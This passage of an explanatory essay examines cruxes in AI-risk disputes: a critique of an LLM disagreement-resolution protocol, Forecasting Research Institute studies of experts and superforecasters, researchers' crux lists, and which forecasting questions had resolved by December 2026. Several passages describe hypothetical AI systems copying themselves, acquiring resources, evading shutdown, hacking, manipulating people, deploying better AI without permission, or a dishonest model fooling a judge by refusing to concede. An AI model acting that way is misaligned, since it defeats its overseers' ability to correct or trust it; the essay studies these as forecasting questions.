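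If the models were really resolving cruxes, they should give up wrong answers much more often than right ones. Jiang and colleagues report how often each model kept or changed each kind of answer, which gives these rates per turn:

| | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

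GPT-4o switched almost every time, whether it was right or wrong. Only Kimi was much more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. These figures probably understate how much the models learned, because a question counts several times if both models kept swapping answers. But they suggest that many of the agreements came from one model giving way.

The models' confidence wasn't a useful warning of error either. Jiang and colleagues argue that disagreement resolution works best when the models are well calibrated, that is, when their confidence matches how often they are right. They convert "high" confidence to 0.75 and measure calibration with the Brier score. A model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it seems to have been almost equally confident whether it was right or wrong.

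No published variation removes the list of conflicts. Jiang and colleagues had models choose the most persuasive of several drafts, and told them to flatter or resist the other model. Accuracy on GPQA stayed between 67% and 71%. When they tried stronger judges with GPT-4o and Claude, debate did about three points better than disagreement resolution.

Two tests would show how much finding cruxes contributes. In one, the models could read each other's reasoning and change their answers, but wouldn't list conflicts. If they did just as well, the list adds nothing. In the other, they would list conflicts for the judge but couldn't change their answers. This would show whether cruxes help a weak judge, which was the original purpose of debate. Until someone runs these tests, the 12.9 points support letting models change their answers but don't show that finding cruxes helps.

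The selection of questions also makes the scores higher than they would be in practice. When two models disagree, both may be wrong, and then switching to the other's answer can't help. If that happened in 30% of disagreements, the 62.1% would fall to about 43%. The protocol does nothing when both models start with the same wrong answer. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

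Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are broadly honest, and say that a dishonest one would be a similar problem for debate. But dishonesty seems to be a bigger problem for their protocol. Against a partner that switches as readily as GPT-4o, a dishonest model could usually win by refusing to change its position, and the judge would almost certainly accept the result. In a debate, the honest model has to keep objecting, so a judge who can follow the argument might notice the lie.

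## Searching for cruxes about extinction risk from AI

People who have studied AI for years disagree widely about whether it will wipe out humanity this century. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with a strong record of accuracy. The two groups worked together for months and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but according to Rosenberg and colleagues, neither persuaded the other much. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, even though the groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

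FRI has looked for the cruxes behind this gap in two projects. In one it interviewed people separately about what would change their minds, and in the other it had people from both sides look for cruxes together.

### Conditional trees

A conditional tree is a branching diagram of questions about the future, in which each answer leads to a new credence and sometimes to a further question. You might first ask whether AI will have caused a disaster by 2030 and then, supposing that it has, whether governments will have AI under control by 2050. The ultimate question for McCaslin and colleagues was whether the human population would fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they worked as follows:

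1. They interviewed 24 people, of whom 21 were experts on AI or existential risk and three were superforecasters. Each gave a probability for the ultimate question.
2. Each person named events that would shift that probability significantly. An event had to be at least 10% likely, though this could be on the supposition that an earlier event in the tree had happened.
3. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions that someone could resolve.
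4. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and what the risk would be if it happened and if it didn't. The researchers ranked the questions by VOI, measured as reduced uncertainty.
5. They compared 13 of the questions with ten questions about AI from two forecasting platforms, choosing those that the most people had forecast.

The third step required a lot of detail. One expert worried that AI systems might take away people's ability to run their own lives. The resulting question resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for over a year, or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

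These were the five highest-scoring questions of each kind:

| Question | Source | Average percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away citizens' assets, votes or freedoms | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers try to shut down an AI that has sought power | Interviews | 1.59% |
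| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | Interviews | 1.37% |
| Success in aligning superintelligent AI | Platforms | 0.28% |
| A well-known bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Brain emulation | Platforms | 0.23% |
| Machines match human intelligence | Platforms | 0.14% |
| Restrictions on computing power | Platforms | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions scored about nine times as high as the platform questions on average (p = .025, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 40). Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

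The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms. People there forecast questions that interest them, and nobody had chosen the ten for what they might reveal about extinction. So the result shows that asking experts for informative questions works better than taking popular ones, which is useful but not very surprising. To show that the 24 interviews were necessary, McCaslin and colleagues would have needed a comparison group that simply wrote the most informative questions it could think of.

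The scores also come from only eight people, all superforecasters and relatively sceptical about the risk. With so few people, an average can be high because one or two would change their minds a great deal. The experts who answered the questions seemed to prefer those about advanced abilities and about alignment (whether AI systems pursue what people intend), while the superforecasters preferred those about concrete harm. McCaslin and colleagues call this evidence weak because few people answered each question.

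The interview questions did fill some gaps in the platform questions. About 20% of the interview questions concerned harm caused by AI, compared with 7% of the platform questions, and 20% concerned alignment, compared with 12%. But the method is laborious, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview, or having language models or a crowd do some of the work.

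### Eight weeks of argument

For the second project, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. The figures below come from their 2024 report on it. An article followed in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 participants, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned group.

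The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year, or the population stayed below a million, for at least a million years.

The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31. The two groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The sceptics also read a set of essays on AI risk and could question experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

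Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the staff turned about 11 of the most promising into questions, for a total of 33, and participants spent up to ten minutes forecasting each one. They spent about an hour on each of four more questions, three of which were reworked versions of the original 33. All of them resolve by the end of 2030, except one about economic growth that resolves in 2070.

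The groups' estimates moved only a little:

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this overstates how much they persuaded each other. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because of how regulators and the public were responding to AI, or might respond. (OpenAI had released GPT-4 just before the project began.) One sceptic doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher, which is conciliation and doesn't require a crux. A few changes did come from the discussions. One concerned participant went from 65% to 55%, partly because they gave more weight to futures in which AI takes control but humans survive.

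### What each group wanted to know

The table shows how much each group would learn from the answers to some of the questions. The figures are medians, given as a percentage of maximum VOI, so they can't be compared with the averages from the interviews.

| By 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
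| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0 |
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0 | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.01% | 1.51% |
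| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0 | 0 |
| The US government requires testing of AI before its release | 0 | 0 |

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people it trusts would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating a change of mind as a sign that something important had happened. Participants probably didn't mean that they would copy the people they trust. Relying on such a sign makes sense for a forecaster, but it is a disappointing crux for anyone trying to settle the dispute, because it doesn't identify the important thing. If you asked the superforecasters what would change their own minds, they might give the same answer.

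Trust was also uneven. The median concerned participant would learn something if superforecasters changed their minds, but the median sceptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers did. One sceptic said that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and that the effect would depend on why they had changed their minds.

Six questions, including the one about economic growth, had no value for the median person in either group, though the answers might still have changed some people's minds. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and the risk, and many didn't think 4% growth would be very surprising, since the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

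The question about mandatory testing shows that a large disagreement need not be a crux. The median concerned participant thought the rule was 80% likely, and the median sceptic thought it was 10% likely, but learning the answer would not have changed either one's view of the risk.

Other zeros probably came from poor wording. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. This idea is called instrumental convergence. But the question was only whether there would be four peer-reviewed examples of it. One participant thought that would be easy to demonstrate, and another said the forecast depended entirely on who was judging.

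When Rosenberg and colleagues rank the questions by median VOI, the groups' top cruxes don't overlap at all, apart from the questions about trusted people. The result is slightly different when the questions are ranked by percent of maximum. Among those resolving by 2030, the question about an AI copying itself then comes second for the sceptics and fifth for the concerned group. It was also the question most likely to bring the groups together.

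### The best shared crux

The full question is whether the evaluator METR (then called ARC Evals), or a project with similar aims, will conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance.

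Each group has 11 people, which makes 121 pairs of opponents. For 49 of these pairs, either the quick or the hour-long version of this question would reduce disagreement more than any other question resolving by 2030. The next best question, about an AI that writes and releases better AI software without permission, came first for only seven pairs.

The hour-long version would close about 5% of the gap for the median pair, a sceptic and a concerned participant whom the report calls Blake and Yael:

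| | Blake | Yael | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Credence after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Credence after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. A no would bring them closer, and it gets more weight because both think it more likely. The compromise between their two probabilities for a yes is about 22%, which gives a value of discrimination (VOD) of 5.35% of the maximum. In percentage points, the expected gap shrinks by about one. (Rosenberg and colleagues also give a figure of 1.2, but that is 5.35% of the 22.7 points, not the average of the two outcomes.)

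The 5% depends heavily on that compromise. If you use Blake's 15% for the chance of a yes, the expected gap shrinks by nearly 10%. If you use Yael's 31.5%, the gap doesn't shrink at all, because the question is a crux for her but hardly for him.

Other pairs would converge much more. Flint, a sceptic at 1.1%, and Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would lose 23% of their disagreement. Riley thought a yes was 55% likely and Flint thought it was 1% likely, so the question could settle a real disagreement between them about the next few years. For many pairs the answer would make no difference, and a few would disagree more.

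Evidence from the 2020s could have a larger effect than the 5%. That figure is for one question, and nobody asked participants what they would think if several surprising things happened together. The figures for separate questions can't be added up, because if AI can copy itself, it probably also does other alarming things. The expected change is also an average that includes the likely case in which little happens. After a yes, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

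The 5% is also a share of what an infallible prediction about the year 2100 would achieve, and a question resolving in 2030 covered seven of the 77 years that remained in 2023. Nobody has calculated the same figure for other long-running disputes, so it is hard to say whether 5% is unusually low.

Better questions may exist, and Rosenberg and colleagues invite readers to look for them. But they doubt that any single question would narrow the disagreement much, arguing that if one could, people would already disagree less. That doesn't follow. One question could completely close the 30-point gap between the supporter and opponent of school uniforms, because they agreed about what each answer would mean and disagreed only about which answer was right. The study found that its two groups seldom agreed about what an answer would mean.

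### Questions that would push the groups apart

The question about the five alignment researchers was the most informative one resolving by 2030 for the concerned group, and was also expected to increase disagreement the most. For the median pair, the expected gap would grow by about 10%. Riley put the risk at 30%, and would lower that to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, the sceptic in the pair, put it at 0.0000001% and wouldn't change her estimate whatever the researchers did. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so the most likely result was that Riley would become more worried and Claire would not. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question wouldn't have changed their estimates either.

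The question about a theoretical solution to alignment has a similar defect. A panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether anyone had found such a solution, and the sceptics had little reason to accept the panel's verdict. Kahneman's rule that both sides must trust the arbiter would have excluded this question.

The one question with a later deadline was about "transformative" growth, meaning a year by 2070 in which the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. It looks like an excellent crux at first. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every concerned participant gave it a higher probability than any sceptic did. It was also the most informative question for the concerned group, at 8.9% of the maximum.

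But the participants didn't agree on what explosive growth would mean for the risk. Ten of the 22 thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. The concerned group split six to five, with the majority expecting it to lower the risk. Some participants thought it would show that very powerful AI existed, while others thought it would show that people had managed to control it. Learning whether it will happen would therefore increase the median pair's disagreement by about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who debate whether AI will cause explosive growth should spend more of their time on what it would imply about the risk.

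### Red flags and green flags

These are the median answers for some of the red flags and green flags (events that would make people much more or much less worried):

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of a yes | Credence now | Credence after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | Sceptics | 0.25% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Sceptics | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
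| AI deliberately sways an election without human direction | Sceptics | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | Sceptics | 5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | Concerned | 5% | 25% | 2% |
| A capable language model can never be made to describe violence | Concerned | 10% | 25% | 8% |

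The sceptics' red flags are all demonstrations that AI is dangerous in practice. Their green flag is a slowdown, which fits their view that AI will become very powerful eventually but perhaps not by 2100. The language model in the last row matters to the concerned group because the question also requires "robust theoretical reasoning" that the model is reliable. Several participants said that meeting this requirement would show that researchers had learned to understand such models.

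If the concerned group is right about the chance that AI will be able to copy itself, the median sceptic should expect to learn about 120 times as much from finding out whether it can as the sceptics' own probabilities imply. This question would then move from eighth to second among the questions most informative to the sceptics.

It is less clear whether a disaster caused by AI would worry the concerned group more. The question was whether AI would kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days, and then, within three years, kill at least 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage. Concerned participants' median credence in catastrophe, if the answer turned out to be yes, was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. The second figure is lower than their initial credence. One of them gave 90% and another gave 6%.

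A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the interview project explained that both answers are reasonable, because a disaster would be a sign that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting. The commenter was surprised that experts in that project thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems took away citizens' assets, votes or freedoms. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, that this kind of harm might not provoke a useful response, and that the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration had expected disasters to lower the risk. That last point is true only of the hour-long forecasts.

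### How reliable the answers are

A small change in how the disaster question was asked turned it from a red flag into a green one, so we should be cautious about the answers to the 33 quick questions. The extra time may not have caused the reversal, because the organisers also clarified the hour-long version, for instance by excluding attacks that could have happened without advanced AI.

There is also some evidence that people didn't know what would change their minds. In the quick forecasts, the concerned group's median credence was 20% if the US adopted at least four of 12 proposed AI policies and 23% if it didn't, so policy seemed to make little difference. But during the project, one concerned participant cut an estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because public attitudes had made a slowdown in AI research more likely. The hour-long version, which required five of the 12 policies, gave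 a larger difference (18% against 28%), so hurried answers may explain part of the inconsistency.

The researchers used each person's other answers to calculate their credence after a no, so errors in those answers carry over. If someone exaggerates how much a yes would worry them, the calculation will also overstate how much a no would reassure them. The researchers dropped thirteen answers, about 2% of the total, because they were logically impossible.

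People can also take the same words to describe different events. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may read "evades deactivation" and imagine a system that resists a government trying to turn it off. A sceptic may imagine a laboratory test that technically meets the criteria. They would then report different credences if the answer were yes, even if they would react identically to the same news. One sceptic objected that the models might have the three abilities "only barely", and that people would respond with better safeguards. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post was unsure what the criteria meant, and thought that on one reading evading shutdown would be much harder than the other two abilities. Clearer wording would help, but Rosenberg and colleagues don't think it would remove the problem.

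With 11 people in each group, much of the ranking could be luck. To check this, the researchers drew many new groups of 11 at random from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and re-ranked the questions for each draw. For the concerned group, the questions about transformative growth and the alignment researchers' estimates almost always stayed near the top. For the sceptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the draws, but much of the order below it was noise.

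The organisers picked participants for their strong disagreement rather than at random, and only four of the 22 started with an estimate above 1% but below 10%. A larger group of people in that range might have had quite different cruxes.

### Agreement over a thousand years

One participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes and a longer period, and the results were more surprising than most of the near-term forecasts. The survey grouped together several severe harms from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. These were the median probabilities that at least one of them would happen:

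| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of severe harm for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because the median in each row can come from a different person. The groups' estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 differ 250-fold, but they nearly agree about severe harm over the next thousand years. The concerned group expects the danger this century, while the sceptics spread it over the next ten centuries.

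The two groups may be worried about different things, though. The survey also asked about each harm separately for the period before 2100. The concerned group gave its highest figure, 12%, to an AI intentionally causing extinction, which the sceptics put at about 0.02%. The sceptics gave their highest figure, 4%, to people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a worldwide surveillance state. The concerned group put such misuse at 2%. If the sceptics have similar harms in mind for later centuries, the two groups agree that something terrible is fairly likely but disagree about what it would be.

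Both groups expected "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. The sceptics gave this a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group gave it 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

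Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed some of the sceptics about what would take so long. These sceptics said a long tail of important tasks might still need people, as with self-driving cars, and physical skills would take longer than mental ones. They also thought society might choose not to use powerful AI, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 without deploying it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

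### Four explanations

Rosenberg and colleagues consider four reasons why the disagreement might have persisted. One is that the groups hadn't engaged properly with each other's arguments, as some critics had suggested after the tournament. At the end of the project, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides. Each group's summary of the other side's case closely matched what the other side had written. For instance, both groups said that the case for low risk rests on how hard it would be to kill everyone and on how many things would have to go wrong.

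The report calls this "moderate evidence" against the explanation in one place and "strong evidence" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because people can list an argument without understanding why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The concerned group also spent much less time on the project. But the sceptics, whom critics had accused of not knowing the arguments, spent 80 hours on them and barely changed their minds.

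The groups also expected different things to happen by 2030, but this explains little of the gap. If it were the main reason, the groups should have given similar estimates of the risk once they supposed the same answer to a question. But across all 37 questions and both possible answers, the smallest ratio between the groups' median credences is 13 to one, after a yes on the hour-long question about disasters (17% against 1.3%). This is better evidence than the 5% figure, because it doesn't depend on how likely anyone thought the answers were. It doesn't show what the groups would think if several of these things happened.

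The third explanation is that the groups expected different things after 2030. The survey supports this, especially the 405-year difference over when AI will take over from humans. But the explanation is partly a restatement of the disagreement, because people who disagree about what AI will have done by 2100 must expect different things to happen before then. Rosenberg and colleagues make it more useful by breaking it down into disagreements about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how likely it was to develop goals that lead to extinction, how difficult killing everyone would remain, and how well society would respond.

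Any of these could be a crux, but the survey's dates don't establish that one is, because they don't show how a sceptic's estimate would change if AI took over in 2045. One sceptic did say his view would be "substantially different" for the 22nd century or later, so timing may well be a crux for him. The groups weren't mainly arguing about whether a catastrophe would leave a few survivors, because their medians were 32% and 1% when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years.

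The last explanation is that the groups reason differently about the future in general. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and theories about it usually turn out wrong. The concerned group started from the observation that many large animals died out when humans spread around the world, and they were more willing to trust an argument with several steps. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would survive alongside something more intelligent.

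A concerned participant called Teshi described the difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure". Suppose there are five independent steps, each equally likely to go well or badly. Someone who thinks extinction requires all five to go badly will put the risk at about 3%, while someone who thinks survival requires all five to go well will put it at about 97%. They can agree about every step and still be 94 points apart. Their crux is how the steps combine, which none of the 37 questions covered.

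The evidence for this explanation is mostly the researchers' impression of the discussions, along with each group's distrust of the other's experts. The explanation is also hard to separate from differences in profession, since nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and the concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and people close to the field. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to find out whether the same people also differ over theoretical arguments in debates unrelated to AI, and whether people who trust such arguments forecast more or less accurately.

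## Cruxes named by AI safety researchers, and what events have settled

AI safety researchers have also set out their own cruxes, independently of any forecasting institute, in personal lists, diagrams, models and dialogues with people who disagree with them. Enough time has passed to compare some of their questions, and some from the Forecasting Research Institute's two projects, with events.

### Personal lists

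In January 2020 Buck Shlegeris, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told a student group at Stanford why he worked on AI safety. The edited talk, *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, builds the case from five claims:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, would be a big deal if someone created it.
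2. There is a decent chance that someone will create it soon, before any other technology that matters as much.
3. It poses an alignment problem that people can solve by thinking ahead, and won't solve otherwise.
4. If his research solved the problem, the people building AGI would use the solution.
5. His research is making progress towards a solution.

The argument depends on all five claims, so each is a crux for it in the strict sense. But becoming more doubtful about one of them needn't change his choice of career. Someone who was 80% sure of each claim, and thought they were independent, would be only 33% sure of all five, but might still think the work worthwhile because so much is at stake.

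None of the five can be settled as worded, because terms like "soon" and "a big deal" come without a date or a measure. Shlegeris also warned his audience that his beliefs had changed over the past year, and that in another year he expected to find many of his remarks dumb.

Another researcher, who summarised the talk, did similar work for different reasons. This person also valued current research for training people who could find solutions later, when there was more evidence, and for giving the field credibility with AI companies. Someone with those reasons could reject the fifth claim and still continue the work.

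### Diagrams and models

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah (2019), uses a diagram to show how different researchers' cruxes relate to one another. The boxes contain disputed hypotheses, and the arrows show which other hypotheses and lines of research each one supports. One hypothesis is that the first AGI will act like a single agent pursuing a goal, rather than a collection of separate services. Others are that AI's abilities will jump suddenly, and that scaling up today's machine learning can produce AGI.

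You can use Cottier and Shah's diagram of hypotheses to trace why two people who are equally worried about AI want to do different research. Cottier and Shah explain each hypothesis but don't set dates or tests that would settle any of them.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project expanded the diagram into a software model, described in a 2022 report. The model covers possible routes to advanced AI, how suddenly it might improve, whether trained systems will develop goals of their own, how much safety research could help, and how people might lose control. Users can enter their own probabilities and could, in principle, find their cruxes by one-way sensitivity analysis, as decision analysts do.

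Changing the probabilities in a model would miss some important cruxes. One is Teshi's, about whether extinction needs everything to go wrong or survival needs everything to go right, because the model's structure already contains an answer. Like the diagram, the model has places for people's credences but no criteria for resolving the questions.

### Dialogues

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of written conversations between Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, and researchers who disagreed with him. He and Richard Ngo discussed whether an AI could be capable enough to protect the world from other AI systems without being dangerous itself. He and Paul Christiano discussed how abruptly AI would become powerful. Christiano expected a fairly smooth build-up, in which AI would visibly transform the economy before it could overpower anyone. Yudkowsky thought the decisive advances might come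 with much less warning.

Neither question could be resolved soon, and Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a near-term event on which their predictions differed. They eventually found that they disagreed about how likely it was that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at 8%.

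Christiano also wrote down in early 2022 how he would update if an AI won a gold medal. He expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to around 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to around 50%. Few researchers have stated their updates so precisely. But the bet was weak evidence about who was right. Someone who thought the two men equally likely to have the better picture of AI would favour Yudkowsky's by only two to one after a gold medal.

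The details of the test also needed clarifying. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the same event, people asked who would grade the answers and what would happen if nobody knew how much computing time a model had used.

A more recent dialogue began with two essays from April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the economy gradually, as earlier inventions did. Later that year the two sides published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own, and that governments should watch for companies secretly using AI to build ever better AI.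 They also agreed that if AGI in a strong sense arrived in the next few years, it would not be a normal technology.

That last point is the kind of if-then agreement that a double crux conversation aims for, but it leaves open whether such AI will arrive soon. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had named a more specific crux for the *AI 2027* side, calling the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". The project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and to come out of it able to do things that Narayanan and Kapoor have calculated it can't. This prediction has a date, roughly 2027 to 2035, but the two sides haven't agreed on how they would recognise the loop. Narayanan and Kapoor have since written a guide to AI as Normal Technology, part of which explains why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

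### The Olympiad gold medal

The 2022 tournament asked forecasters what year an AI would first win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert said 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability and experts had given it 8.6%.

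This question has resolved, but the tournament's organizers hadn't asked anyone how a gold medal would change their estimate of extinction risk. Christiano's figures don't show this either, because they are about when AI will become powerful and how abruptly.

### Five questions from the 2023 collaboration

Rosenberg and colleagues did ask for updates. These are each group's median answers for five of their questions, with the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 in the third and fourth columns:

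| By 2030 | Chance of a yes (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk after a yes / a no | Sceptics' risk after a yes / a no | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% | Achieved, subject to a panel's ruling |
| AI forecasts better than superforecasters | 33% / 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% | Open |
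| AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% | Open |
| Developers try to shut down an AI that has sought power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% | Open |
| AI writes and deploys better AI without permission | 10% / 2% | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.10% | Open |

The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't show any one person's change of mind.

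The first question was whether an AI system would be "responsible for the solution" to the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checkers the next day. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations.

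The remaining doubt is about the word "responsible", which the question defines to mean that a panel from Open Philanthropy judges that "key pieces of a solution were identified using prompts to an AI system". MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This very probably meets the definition, which doesn't require an AI to work alone, but the question resolves only when the panel rules.

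The participants had said they would learn little about the risk from the answer. The median sceptic expected to learn nothing, and the median concerned participant expected to learn 0.29% as much as they would from knowing the future. The concerned group had also thought a yes half as likely as the sceptics had, so they had more reason to be surprised by the proof.

**Forecasting skill.** The test is whether an AI system in 2030 will be "more accurate than the median forecast from a team of 10 superforecasters". The AI and the team would answer the same 100 questions and be compared by Brier score. Half the questions would have a long history of data (such as the price of oil), and half would not (such as a mayoral election in a small town).

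The nearest real contest is a series run by the forecasting site Metaculus. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives its results up to the second quarter of 2025, when professional forecasters beat the bots by about 20 points. It also argues against trusting papers that claim parity based on questions that had already resolved, because the answers can leak into what the models see. The Metaculus results are well over a year old, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do today. Even a clear win for the bots in this series would not meet the question's wording, which requires a test on its own set of 100 questions. An AI could also pass that test in 2027 without resolving the question, which concerns 2030.

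**Copying itself and evading shutdown.** This was the best shared crux in the study. It requires METR or a similar evaluator to find that a model has all three abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues print the full criteria, which also require the model to be able to make an executable plan for duplicating itself "without direct human intervention". The evaluator can show the abilities in a test that closely simulates the real world. Each evaluator decides what counts as "effective", and if several disagree, a panel determines what most of them believe.

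A report that a model did well on one or two of the abilities would therefore not settle the question, however alarming. The question stays open until an evaluator affirms all three or 2030 ends. Using the question as an early warning would require tracking each ability separately.

**Shutdown after power-seeking.** The developers must try to "disable or destroy an AI system of their own creation" that cost at least $10 million, after it shows at least one of seven behaviours. These include hacking, opening a bank account or crypto wallet, manipulating people into acting for it, and evading attempts to restrict it.

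The first half of this question is much easier to satisfy than the second. A model that hacks into a computer during a security test might satisfy the first half, although it's unclear whether an AI acts "autonomously" when its developers have told it to hack something. But if the company responded by pausing a training run, holding back a release or tightening the model's permissions, that wouldn't clearly count as trying to disable the model, and there is no named judge to decide. This was a ten-minute question, and it needed more time because the concerned group's estimate depended on the answer, with a median of 30% after a yes and about 18% after a no.

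**AI that writes AI.** This question requires an AI to write software better at writing AI software "without being asked", and then deploy it "without asking for permission". AI systems now speed up AI research a good deal, but that doesn't meet the wording as long as people assign the work and companies decide what to deploy. The question was meant to detect an AI slipping out of human control and doesn't cover companies deliberately handing their research over to AI, which is what most changed forecasters' minds in 2026.

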